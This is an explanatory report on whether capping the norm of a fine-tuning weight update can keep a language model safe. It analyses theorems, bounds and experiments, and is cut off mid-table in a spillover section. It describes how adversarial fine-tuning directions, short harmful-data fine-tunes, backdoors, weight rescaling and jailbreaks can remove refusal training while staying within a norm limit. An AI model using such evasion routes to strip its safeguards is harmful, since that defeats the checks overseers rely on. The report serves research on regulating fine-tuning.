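# Frobenius-Norm Limits on Fine-Tuning: What Bounding a Weight Change Can and Cannot Constrain

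## What it means to limit a fine-tuning update by its norm

A norm limit caps the distance between a language model's weights (the learned numbers inside it) before and after further training. The hope is that a model that stays close to a known one cannot gain much capability or become much more dangerous than the known model was.

A language model is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers (vectors), passes them through a series of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Most of the computation in a layer consists of multiplying the incoming vector by a weight matrix, a rectangular table of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights through many small adjustments, most of which slightly improve the model's predictions on the training data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*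 (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions and describes the resulting machinery as effectively opaque to human observers. Even so, anyone who holds two models of the same design can subtract one set of weights from the other, which makes it conceivable to limit the distance between them without being able to interpret either set.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, called the base model, on new data. The base model may be a raw text predictor or, more often in debates about safety, a finished assistant that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg include several methods under the term, such as training on examples from one field of work, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the base weights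 and learns a separate change of small rank, where rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning can adjust 16,777,216 numbers, while a LoRA change of rank 8 is built from two thin matrices with a total of 65,536 numbers.

### The update and its norm

Let W₀ be a weight matrix of the base model and W the same matrix after fine-tuning. The update is the difference, Δ = W − W₀. For example, if a toy base matrix has the rows (1.0, 0.2) and (−0.5, 2.0), and fine-tuning changes them to (1.3, 0.2) and (−0.5, 2.4), the update has 0.3 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

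The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For this update it is √(0.09 + 0.16) = √0.25 = 0.5. This is the straight-line distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning, with each weight treated as one coordinate. The update is therefore small if the weights move far during training but return close to their starting values.

Only the total size enters the calculation. Moving one weight by 0.5 gives the same norm as the update above, and so does moving all four by 0.25. In the matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, shifting every weight by 0.001 gives a norm of about 4.1, exactly as much as shifting a single weight by 4.1 and leaving more than sixteen million others alone. (The spectral norm, the most by which a matrix can stretch any input vector, does separate some of these cases.)

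### Kinds of norm limit

The rule is ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the maximum distance allowed. Two rules of this form can differ considerably in which updates they allow.

A norm limit can apply to each block of weights separately or to all the weights together. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) limits each block, whereas *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) puts a single limit on all the weights. Squared norms add up, so if each of a model's 100 matrices moves by 0.5, the whole model moves by √(100 × 0.25) = 5. A whole-model limit of 5 would also let a fine-tuner leave 99 matrices unchanged and move the last one by 5, ten times as far as a per-matrix limit of 0.5 allows. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, 2020) uses separate limits for practical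 reasons. They make training more manageable, and someone adapting an image network from photographs to paintings may want to let the early layers move further.

A limit can also be absolute, fixing ε as a plain number, or relative, capping the norm of the update divided by the norm of the base weights. The toy base matrix has a norm of √(1 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 4) = 2.3, so the update's norm of 0.5 is 22 per cent of it. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix whose entries are typically around 0.02 in size has a norm of about 82, so an update of the same norm would be only 0.6 per cent of it. An absolute ε therefore means little unless we know which matrix it applies to. Gouk and colleagues' bound on overfitting includes a relative measure among its factors, namely each layer's permitted distance divided by a cap on that layer's norm.

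The limit can be a hard cap or a penalty. A hard cap rules out every update larger than ε, and a training program can enforce it by pulling the weights back to the boundary whenever a step overshoots. A penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with distance, so the weights can still move far if doing so improves the fit to the new data enough to offset the penalty. Chen and colleagues state their problem as a cap but run their experiments with a penalty, reasoning that a tighter cap is in effect a heavier penalty. Gouk and colleagues argue that this equivalence holds for linear models but fails in deep networks. A regulator can check a cap by measuring the finished weights, whereas a penalty is part of the training procedure, and the same penalty can lead to quite different distances.

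Norm limits are easy to confuse with other kinds of limits. A limit on rank restricts the number of independent directions in which the update acts, but a rank-1 update can still have a very large norm. A limit on the number of changed weights doesn't restrict how far each of them moves. A limit on training compute restricts the number of arithmetic operations used in training, but not where the weights end up.

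### Where the idea comes from

Researchers kept weights close to their starting values to improve accuracy before anyone connected the practice with safety. They did this in transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a network trained on a large dataset to a task with few examples. The intuition was that weights near their starting values lose less of what the network learned from the large dataset. In 2018 Li and colleagues introduced L2-SP, which penalises the squared distance between the new weights and the pre-trained ones. Gouk and colleagues trace the idea further back, to work on adapting linear support vector machines, an older type of classifier, from one domain to another.

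Chen and colleagues apply the constraint to safety. They start from a model that has already had safety training, confine fine-tuning to a neighbourhood of its weights, and assume that the result will be about as safe. Shang and colleagues' scheme comes closest to a rule that an authority could impose. A verifier, such as a regulator or an auditor, specifies which updates are allowed, and the fine-tuner supplies a cryptographic proof of compliance. Norm-bounded updates are one of the classes the scheme covers. Shang and colleagues warn that compliance does not guarantee benign behaviour, and leave the choice of ε to the verifier.

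Existing and proposed policies mostly use compute thresholds instead. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification introduces or amplifies risks. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

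Fine-tuning is a known weak point of compute rules. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a developer whose model falls below a regulatory compute threshold and who then fine-tunes it on general-purpose data, again using less compute than the threshold, although the total exceeds it. This may make it appealing to measure how much fine-tuning changes a model instead of how much compute it uses. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) moves in that direction by suggesting that licences for open models might require a KL regulariser during fine-tuning. KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's, so the regulariser would restrain changes in behaviour, not in weights.

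No policy paper or forum post appears to propose allowing fine-tuning as long as the norm of the update stays below some limit. This report therefore reconstructs the argument for such a rule from the motives behind related proposals, and no particular author is committed to it.

### The argument in four premises

1. The base model is acceptably safe.
2. A small change in the weights makes only a small change in behaviour.
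3. Dangerous capabilities or dispositions require a large change in the weights.
4. A regulator or developer can choose a suitable limit and check that a fine-tuned model obeys it.

If all four hold, a model inside the limit is about as safe as its base, and an inspector can establish this without testing the model's behaviour. That would be very useful, because behavioural tests sample only a few of the inputs that users might type.

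To support the conclusion, premise 1 has to mean that the base model is safe under adversarial pressure and in the setting where people will use the fine-tuned version. Much of an assistant's safety depends on its refusing to use knowledge it has, and Scher and colleagues note that it is relatively easy to craft inputs that get around such refusals. These "jailbreaks" work on unchanged weights, at a distance of zero, so no choice of ε affects them. Safety also depends on use. Hacker and Holweg contrast a model that writes a humorous birthday poem with one that gives mental health advice. The stakes differ, though the underlying system may be much the same. If premise 1 means only that the base model's risks are known and tolerated, a norm limit could at most ensure that fine-tuning adds little to them.

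Premise 2 needs a bound on how much the model's behaviour can change for a given distance moved. Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes that, within the permitted neighbourhood, the model's average log-probability for the desired answers to safety prompts changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved (Lipschitz continuity). So the safety gap, their measure of how far the model falls short of the desired answers, grows by at most L × ε. With ε = 0.5 and L = 0.1, that is at most 0.05. With L = 100 it is at most 50, enough for a near-certain refusal to become practically impossible. How tightly the norm limit constrains the safety gap therefore depends on the size of L for the model in question.

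A second difficulty is that an average shift can be small even when the shift on one prompt is large. Over 10,000 prompts, an average shift of 0.001 in log-probability is compatible with no change on 9,999 of them and a shift of 10 on the last, which multiplies or divides the probability of an answer by about 22,000. If that one prompt is a request for help with a weapon, the small average does not show that the model is still safe, so the argument works only if premise 2 holds for the worst relevant prompt. In experiments on Llama-2-7B, Chen and colleagues found that a tighter constraint better preserved the behaviour from the earlier alignment training. But they used Orca, a general collection of instructions that includes summarising and reasoning tasks, in place of safety training data, so the result concerns ordinary instruction-following more than the rare requests that matter most.

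Premise 3 could be true even if premise 2 were false. Perhaps a short update can transform a model's tone or usual topics, while giving it the ability to plan a cyberattack takes a long one. Premise 3 requires every update that makes the model dangerous to be longer than ε, so one short dangerous update is enough to refute it, however many long ones there are. Typical update lengths in non-adversarial training runs can't settle whether the premise is true, because a hostile fine-tuner can search for a short dangerous update. Shang and colleagues assume such an adversary, who may edit weights directly as well as train them, and who may want to remove safety training or plant a backdoor (bad behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears).

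Some research supports the intuition that dangerous changes are large. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a minimal transformation on top of them, and Prakash and colleagues (2024), who concluded that it enhances existing mechanisms more than it changes them. These findings can be read as evidence that new abilities are hard to add by fine-tuning, but they also suggest that a small change may be enough to bring out a dangerous ability the base model already has. Premise 3 covers both teaching a new ability and eliciting an existing one, and it may well be true only of teaching.

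As for premise 4, a suitable ε must be larger than the distance that useful fine-tuning needs and smaller than the distance to the nearest dangerous model. If useful fine-tuning has to move the weights as far as the nearest dangerous model, no ε will work. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, constraining the weights held back improvement on the new task more than mixing safety examples into the training data did. Checking compliance looks easier than choosing ε. An inspector who has both sets of weights can compute the norm of their difference directly, and one who may not see them would need a proof of the kind that Shang and colleagues construct. Either way, all parties must agree on which model counts as W₀. If each fine-tuned model could serve as the base for the next, ten rounds of 0.5 in the same direction would each comply with a limit of 0.5 but would end at a distance of 5 from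 the model whose safety someone had assessed.

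## What a small norm guarantees about a model's outputs

Premise 2 of the argument for norm limits is that a small change in the weights makes only a small change in behaviour. A version of this is easy to prove for a single matrix. The spectral norm of an update, written ‖Δ‖₂, is the largest factor by which the update can stretch any input vector. Fine-tuning therefore shifts the matrix's output on an input x by at most ‖Δ‖₂ × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Since the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, a Frobenius-norm limit of ε caps this shift at ε × ‖x‖. But many updates of the same norm cause a far smaller shift, and a language model passes its input through hundreds of matrices rather than just one.

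### Equal norms with unequal effects

Suppose a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix receives an input whose entries are each about 1 in size, so the input's length is about √4,096 = 64. Fine-tuning adds an update of Frobenius norm 1 to the matrix.

A rank-one update responds to a single direction in the input and changes the output in a single direction. The output changes by 1 × 64 = 64, the most the norm allows, when that input direction is parallel to x, and not at all when it is perpendicular to x.

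Adding an independent random number of magnitude about 1/4,096 (0.00024) to each weight spreads the same norm over the whole matrix. Each entry of the output then changes by a sum of 4,096 terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, leaving about √4,096 × 0.00024 ≈ 0.016. The output has 4,096 entries, so it moves by about √4,096 × 0.016 ≈ 1. The spectral norm of this update is about 0.03, so even the worst-case input of length 64 would move the output by only about 2.

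So two updates of equal Frobenius norm can differ 64-fold in their effect on the same input. The effect depends on how well the individual changes are coordinated, not on how many weights change. Adding 1/4,096 to every weight gives another rank-one update with a spectral norm of 1, although its individual changes are as small as the random ones.

Fine-tuning tends to produce coordinated changes. For a single input vector, the gradient of the loss with respect to a matrix is the product of that input and an error signal from the later layers, so it has rank one and is aligned with the input. A real update combines many examples, and optimisers reshape the gradient, so the result is less concentrated in one direction. Still, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes weight updates of low stable rank as common with Adam, a standard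 optimiser for language models. Stable rank is the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm. It is 1 for the rank-one update above and about 1,000 for the random one.

### How changes build up from layer to layer

A shift in one layer's output changes the input to the next, so a guarantee for a whole network must account for how much differences can grow from layer to layer. The usual tool is Lipschitz continuity. A function f is L-Lipschitz if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs, so it never multiplies a difference by more than L. For multiplication by a matrix, the smallest such L is the matrix's spectral norm. ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, is 1-Lipschitz.

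Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, work out the bound for a plain chain of matrices with ReLU between them. Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of the base matrix at layer i, δᵢ the spectral norm of its update, and Dᵢ the distance between the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models at that layer. Dᵢ has two sources. The fine-tuned matrix multiplies the difference arriving from earlier layers by at most sᵢ + δᵢ. The update also acts on the base model's own signal, whose length is at most s₁ × … × sᵢ₋₁ × ‖x‖. Together:

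Dᵢ ≤ (sᵢ + δᵢ) × Dᵢ₋₁ + δᵢ × s₁ × … × sᵢ₋₁ × ‖x‖

Both models start from the same input, so D₀ = 0. If all n layers have the same s and δ, combining the steps gives Dₙ ≤ ((s + δ)ⁿ − sⁿ) × ‖x‖.

If a network has 32 layers whose base matrices each have a spectral norm of 2, and fine-tuning changes each matrix by 0.01, or 0.5%, the bound on the change in output is (2.01³² − 2³²) × ‖x‖, about 7.4 × 10⁸ times the length of the input. Neyshabur and colleagues' simpler but looser formula gives 1.9 × 10⁹ times the length of the input.

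The bound is correct, and some networks reach it. If every base matrix doubles its input and every update adds another 0.01 times the input, the output for an input with positive entries changes by the full amount the bound allows. But the base model's output in that network is 2³² (4.3 × 10⁹) times the input, so fine-tuning has changed it by 17 per cent. In a trained network, a layer's input rarely lines up with the direction the layer stretches most, while the bound has to allow for perfect alignment at all 32 layers.

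A language model computes a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), then converts the scores into probabilities. A guarantee that no score moves by more than 0.1 would be useful, because no token's probability could then change by a factor of more than e^0.2, or about 1.22. A bound of 7.4 × 10⁸ times the input norm ‖x‖ allows any change in the probabilities. Lowering the bound to 1 × ‖x‖ would require keeping the change in each matrix below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for storing weights, the smallest possible change to a weight of 0.02 is about 0.0001, so changing even one such weight would exceed the limit.

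With base matrices of spectral norm 1, the same updates would give a bound of (1.01³² − 1) × ‖x‖, or 0.37 times the input's length. How much a given ε guarantees therefore depends heavily on the base model. A product of layer norms also appears in theory specific to fine-tuning. In *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, Li and Zhang (2021) cap the Frobenius distance each layer can move from its base weights. They add each layer's cap to the norm of its base matrix, and their bound on the error on new data includes the product of these sums.

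Relative norms lead to a bound of a similar shape. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, bound the relative change in a network's output by

κ²ᴸ × [(1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × … × (1 + r_L) − 1]

Here L is the number of layers, r is each layer's relative norm, and κ caps the ratio between the most and the least that any one matrix stretches an input. The formula omits a further factor for the activation function. With 32 layers and a relative norm of 0.6 per cent in each, the bracket is 0.21. If κ is 1, the output changes by at most 21 per cent. If κ is 2, the bracket is multiplied by 4³², about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the guarantee is again useless.

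The condition on κ applies to the updates as well as to the weights. A LoRA update maps most input directions to zero, so its κ is infinite and the theorem does not cover it. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail and argue that a little noise in the updates will often make it hold, but this does not help with LoRA, whose updates are low-rank by construction.

Their experiments suggest that the growth with depth isn't just an artefact of the proof. They trained networks with 2 and 16 layers to recognise handwritten digits, then moved all the weights along the gradient. The loss grew roughly exponentially with the relative size of the move in the deep network, and much more slowly in the shallow one.

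### Residual connections, normalisation and attention

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, are not plain chains of matrices, and their additional parts pull the bound in different directions.

A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, giving x + block(x). If the block is c-Lipschitz, the sum is (1 + c)-Lipschitz. With c = 0.1, 32 blocks multiply a difference by at most 1.1³², or about 21. With c = 1, as Newhouse and colleagues point out, the bound can double at every layer, which brings back the factor of 2³². They replace the plain sum, which ordinary language models use, with a weighted average of x and block(x). This removes the doubling as long as the blocks stay 1-Lipschitz and the vectors stay short.

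Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its size, so the vector reaching the final matrix always has roughly the same length. This rules out outputs hundreds of millions of times too large. But if that length is 64, fine-tuning can still move the vector by up to 128, enough to reverse it exactly, so the limit excludes hardly any behaviour. Normalisation can also magnify differences, since dividing a short vector by its small size enlarges any shift in it by the same factor. Newhouse and colleagues removed the normalisation layers from their models so that every operation would have a usable Lipschitz constant.

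Attention lets each position in a text gather information from other positions, in proportions that depend on products between their vectors. Kim and colleagues proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, because the sensitivity at one position can grow with the spread of the vectors at the other positions, which has no limit. A finite constant exists if the inputs stay within a fixed distance of zero. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this restriction as minor, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. But the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the known bounds on the constant grow with the length of the text and the size of the vectors.

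These results are about changes to the input, not to the weights, but they matter here because changing a weight in an early layer affects the output by changing the input to all the later layers.

Newhouse and colleagues tried to build transformers with a small input bound. They capped the spectral norm of each matrix throughout training, in models with 145 million weights. A model that was at most 10-Lipschitz predicted 21 per cent of next tokens correctly, against 39.4 per cent for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to loosen the caps until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. They infer that the model operates far from the worst case and that the bound may be very loose. This is reassuring about ordinary text, but it doesn't show how the model would respond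 to an input or update chosen to produce an extreme response. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant would settle this, but is computationally hard.

Tiny models can perform decently even with a small bound. A three-layer transformer from the same project reached 60 per cent accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2.

### A theorem about staying near an aligned model

Chen, Shen and colleagues avoid the product of layer norms by assuming that safety has a Lipschitz constant L inside a ball of radius ε around the aligned model. It follows that the safety gap grows by at most L × ε. The one-line proof splits the new safety gap into the old gap plus the change, which the assumption bounds. The theorem's substance is therefore all in the assumption, especially the size of L.

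A finite L nearly always exists, because a network's log-probabilities vary continuously with its weights and can't be infinitely steep inside a closed ball. But a regulator needs to know the value of L, which is the steepest average slope anywhere in a ball with billions of dimensions. The slope at the centre is a poor guide to it, because safety training will usually have brought the safety loss near a minimum there. The loss is almost flat near that minimum but may steepen quickly further out. L also depends on ε, so doubling the radius can more than double the permitted decline in safety, because the larger ball may include steeper regions.

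A companion theorem concerns capability. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the aligned model, and let L′ bound how quickly that gradient changes. Chen, Shen and colleagues conclude that the best model in the ball improves the task loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L′). The proof uses a step of length ‖g‖/L′, so the ball's radius must be at least that large. The theorem as stated omits this condition, even though a ball of radius zero allows no improvement. For a smaller radius ε, the same reasoning guarantees an improvement of at least ε‖g‖/2.

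Within such a small ball, if L stays roughly constant, the permitted loss of safety and the guaranteed gain in capability both shrink in proportion to ε. Tightening the limit therefore trades capability for safety at a fixed rate that depends on L and g, which the limit does not control.

In the experiments on Llama-2-7B, a tighter constraint better preserved what the model had learned from Orca. This tests the direction of the prediction but not its size. Chen, Shen and colleagues did not estimate L, so a regulator can't use the results to choose an ε that would keep the safety gap below a given level. They also fine-tuned only with rank-16 LoRA on the query and value matrices in the attention layers. This involved training about 8.4 million parameters, whereas an adversary could alter any of the model's seven billion weights.

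### Random changes and chosen changes of equal size

How quickly a model's loss changes as its weights move depends on the direction of the movement. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random directions with the most damaging direction they could find. They tested chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests.

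For what they call the most-case landscape, they added random noise to every weight and gradually increased its scale. Qwen2.5-7B kept a perfect safety score up to noise of 0.001 per weight. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge did not change up to 0.0015. Coding was more fragile, falling from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at 0.003 and to zero at 0.006. Chen, Wei and colleagues describe this shape as a basin: performance is nearly constant inside it and collapses outside. Allowing for a small drop in scores, they put the size of Qwen's basin at 0.003 per weight, which over seven billion weights makes a total distance of about 251. (They also use values of 0.01 and 0.03 in other parts of the paper.)

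The worst-case landscape came from a search for the single direction that did the most damage, with the move kept the same length as the noise. Every score for all three models fell to its lowest level at the smallest distance plotted.

The contrast comes from the geometry of high dimensions. In seven billion dimensions, a random move of length 251 goes only about 0.003 along any particular direction chosen beforehand, so even a very long random move barely tests the most harmful direction. The same effect appeared in the single matrix, where random changes mostly cancelled but coordinated ones did not. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) makes a related criticism of proofs that rely on equal noise in every weight, because networks are much more sensitive to some weight directions than to others.

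More sampling would not remove the problem, because a hostile fine-tuner needs only one direction that lowers the safety score. Using 100,000 samples, Chen, Wei and colleagues established with 99 per cent confidence that, at a noise scale of 0.01, over 90 per cent of random directions leave Qwen's safety score unchanged, but the remaining directions may still change it.

Actual fine-tuning falls between the two extremes. Chen, Wei and colleagues measured how far several versions of Qwen2.5-7B lie from the chat model:

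| Model or boundary | Distance from the chat model |
|---|---|
| Edge of the basin for random noise | 251 |
| Official version for very long texts | 152 |
| Raw pre-trained model, before chat training | 26 |
| After one run on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | 3.14 |
| After fine-tuning on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests | 0.071 |
| Edge of the region with a theoretical guarantee | 0.01 |

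They then measured the scores along some of these directions, extending each line to the same lengths as the noise. Towards the long-text version, 152 away, the landscape resembled that of random noise. The basin was narrower and steeper along the Alpaca direction. Along the AdvBench direction, safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. Because they extended the lines, these curves compare directions, not the finished models. Even so, the AdvBench run had the shortest distance in the table, and its direction was the most dangerous to safety of those tested.

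The raw pre-trained model is just as much of a problem for a norm limit. Chen, Wei and colleagues excluded raw models from their tests because such models cannot hold a conversation. This one is only 26 away from the chat model, about a tenth of the way to the edge of the basin, so a norm limit set anywhere near the edge would let a fine-tuner undo all of Qwen's chat and safety training.

Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning should do less damage than random noise of the same size, since its purpose is to improve the model. Their result for the long-text version fits this, but the Alpaca result shows that the argument doesn't hold for every harmless-looking dataset. The basin appears when each answer is scored as right or wrong, but becomes a smooth slope when the measure is the probability of the right answer, so pass/fail scores can hide a gradual loss of confidence. Chen,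 Wei and colleagues reply that the stability isn't just a product of pass/fail scoring, because Qwen with noise added to its weights still refused a request to help hack a government database, even as the wording of its refusals changed.

Training can make a model more tolerant of noise in its weights. Li and Zhang added noise of 0.01 per weight to image classifiers and found a loss of 1.45 on bird photographs for a network fine-tuned from a pre-trained start, against 3.77 for one trained from random weights. Among the Qwen models, the smallest, with half a billion weights, had hardly any basin, meaning a region around its weights where performance stays stable. The 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Noise tolerance is good evidence that a model will withstand accidental weight changes, but poor evidence that it will withstand changes chosen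 by an attacker.

#### A guarantee that covers chosen changes

Chen, Wei and colleagues do derive a guarantee for every direction at once, by a method called randomised smoothing. Instead of running the fine-tuned weights as they are, the operator adds random noise of scale σ to them. The model is then one draw from a cloud of possible models, and fine-tuning moves the centre of the cloud. If the centre moves by much less than σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so the average scores over the two must be nearly equal, however erratic the network is. In symbols, if the average score before fine-tuning is p, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average score afterwards is at least

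Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Smoothing thus gives a known value for L, which the theorem of Chen, Shen and colleagues leaves unspecified. The average score can change by at most 1/(√(2π) × σ) per unit of distance. When σ is 0.003, this limit is 133, which is large. With p = 0.9, the guaranteed safety score drops to 0.5 once the weights have moved by 0.0038, and to 0.02 once they have moved by 0.01. Even the AdvBench run moved them much further, by 0.071.

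More noise would widen the guaranteed region, but guaranteeing a score of 0.5 at the distance of the Alpaca run would require a σ of about 2.5. That is more than a hundred times the size of a weight of 0.02, and noise on that scale would destroy the model. The guarantee also covers only models that run with the noise added, so it doesn't apply when a fine-tuner releases the weights without noise.

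### Different weights, same behaviour

Distance between weights can also overstate a change in behaviour, because many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function.

A large weight change can leave a model's outputs unchanged, because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons only swaps their rows in the matrix that feeds them and their columns in the matrix that takes their outputs. If those matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, with random entries and a Frobenius norm of about 82 each, shuffling all the neurons between them moves each matrix by about √2 × 82 = 116, and the pair by 164. That is more than fifty times as far as the Alpaca run moved Qwen. Chen, Wei and colleagues note that transformers have this symmetry in their feed-forward layers, and that rotating the query and key matrices together in an attention layer also has no effect on the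 outputs.

On its own, permutation only causes false alarms. Ordinary fine-tuning does not shuffle neurons, and an inspector who suspected a shuffle could match the neurons up again before measuring. Still, because shuffling is possible, a large distance is not evidence of a large change in outputs. Permutation also makes premise 3, that dangerous changes are large, slightly harder to satisfy, because a dangerous model has an enormous number of equivalent copies and the limit fails if even one of them lies within ε of the base model.

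Rescaling is a bigger problem, because it changes how strict a given ε is. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input doubles its output, so multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues use this rescaling in their proof to give all layers the same spectral norm. Attention layers allow the same rescaling between their value and output matrices.

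How far a norm limit lets the output change depends on how the base model's weights are scaled. Bernstein and colleagues use the example of a network with two weights, f(x) = a × b × x. Suppose that a = b = 1 and that the limit lets each weight move by 0.1. The output can then rise by at most 21 per cent, to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times the input. If the base model is rescaled to a = 10 and b = 0.1, it computes the same function, but the same limit now allows 10.1 × 0.2 = 2.02, which roughly doubles the output. It also allows b = 0, which makes the output zero.

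A relative limit for each matrix solves this case. If each weight may move by 10 per cent, the output can grow by 21 per cent both before and after the rescaling. But one can also rescale neurons individually. Suppose a matrix has two rows of norm 1, each containing the incoming weights of one neuron. The norm of the matrix is √2, so a 10 per cent limit allows a change of 0.14. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the norm of the matrix to about 10. The limit now allows a change of 1.0, which is enough to set all of the second neuron's incoming weights to zero.

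The developer of the base model can make the same ε lax or strict, without changing the model's behaviour, by choosing the scale of each layer before release. A fine-tuner can't do this if the parties have agreed on W₀ in advance. In the proof scheme of Shang and colleagues, the provider of the base model is trusted.

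## Why small updates can change behaviour outside the training task

The bounds in the previous section limit how far an update can shift a model's outputs. They do not show whether ordinary fine-tuning on a few examples will also change outputs that the fine-tuner meant to leave unchanged. Researchers call such changes spillover.

A linear model shows how an update made for one input can change the output on others. The model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a fine-tuner wants to raise the output by 1 on an example whose input vector has length 100. The smallest update that does this points in the same direction as the example and has a norm of 0.01, since 0.01 × 100 = 1. The same update raises the output by 2 on an input twice as long in the same direction, but doesn't change it on an input perpendicular to the example. We therefore can't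 predict the amount of spillover from the norm alone.

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to nonlinear models. It proves that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning on a few examples must cause spillover even though the weights barely move.

### Tangent-space overlap

In a nonlinear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights has the same role as the input in a linear model. It measures how much the output on a given input x changes when each weight changes slightly. We write this gradient, taken at the base model, as the row vector J_x, and assume for simplicity that the model outputs a single number.

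The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of all linear combinations of the training examples' gradients, which is the row space of the matrix J_S whose rows are those gradients. With m examples, it has at most m dimensions, while the model may have billions of weights. The first step of gradient descent always lies in this space.

The population tangent kernel K describes how strongly a weight change in each direction affects outputs on other inputs, which can be any population whose answers should stay the same. K is the average of J_xᵀJ_x over that population. For a small update Δ, the average squared change in these outputs is about ΔᵀKΔ. Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half that average, so it is about ½ΔᵀKΔ.

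Tangent-space overlap, γ, is the sensitivity of the other outputs to the least disruptive direction in the tangent space:

γ² = the smallest value of vᵀKv / ‖v‖² over all nonzero v in the tangent space

In the linear example, γ is 200 if the other inputs are all twice as long as the training example and parallel to it. Moving the weights by 0.01 within the tangent space then changes the other outputs by 2. If the other inputs are all perpendicular to the example, γ is zero.

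### The lower bound and its proof

Let r be the list of gaps between the base model's outputs on the training examples and the new target outputs, so that ‖r‖ is the size of the intended edit. Let σ be the spectral norm of J_S, the most that the outputs on the training examples can change per unit of movement. If gradient descent fits the new targets and the edit is small enough, then

spillover ≥ c × (γ × ‖r‖ / σ)²

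where c is a positive constant that does not depend on the model. For a linear model c is ½, and the example gives ½ × (200 × 1 / 100)² = 2, which is exactly half the squared change of 2.

This bound depends on how sensitive the other outputs are compared with the outputs being edited, not on the norm of the update. If all inputs in the linear example were ten times as long, an update of norm 0.001 would achieve the same edit. However, γ and σ would both be ten times as large, so the spillover would still be 2.

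In a linear model, changing the training outputs by r requires an update of norm at least ‖r‖/σ. Gradient descent finds the shortest update that fits the new outputs. This update lies in the tangent space, where each unit of movement changes the other outputs by at least γ, so they change by at least γ‖r‖/σ in total.

In a nonlinear model the gradients change as the weights move, so later steps can leave the original tangent space. Awasthi and colleagues therefore work in the "lazy" regime, where the weights move so little that the model is almost linear in them. They show that the part of the update inside the tangent space grows in proportion to the size of the edit, ‖r‖, while the part outside grows at most with ‖r‖². The error from treating the outputs as linear also shrinks faster than the spillover does, so for a small enough edit, neither that error nor the part of the update outside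 the tangent space can cancel the spillover.

Earlier work on lazy training used the fact that the weights stay close to their starting point to show that training converges. Here the same fact guarantees that training also changes behaviour on other inputs, because it keeps the update in directions that affect them.

### Experiments on small models

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model, a two-layer network, and a model with one attention layer followed by a small multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each input was a sequence of five 80-entry vectors. They pre-trained each model on 5,000 inputs drawn equally from two populations, A and B, with labels from a randomly generated network. Then they altered the labels on a few inputs from A, fine-tuned all the weights on those inputs, and measured how much the outputs changed on 1,000 inputs from B. They averaged the results for each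 condition over 40 trials.

In one set of experiments, the vectors in A and B lay close to two six-dimensional subspaces, which shared between none and all of their directions. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover rose as follows:

| Model | No shared directions | All directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
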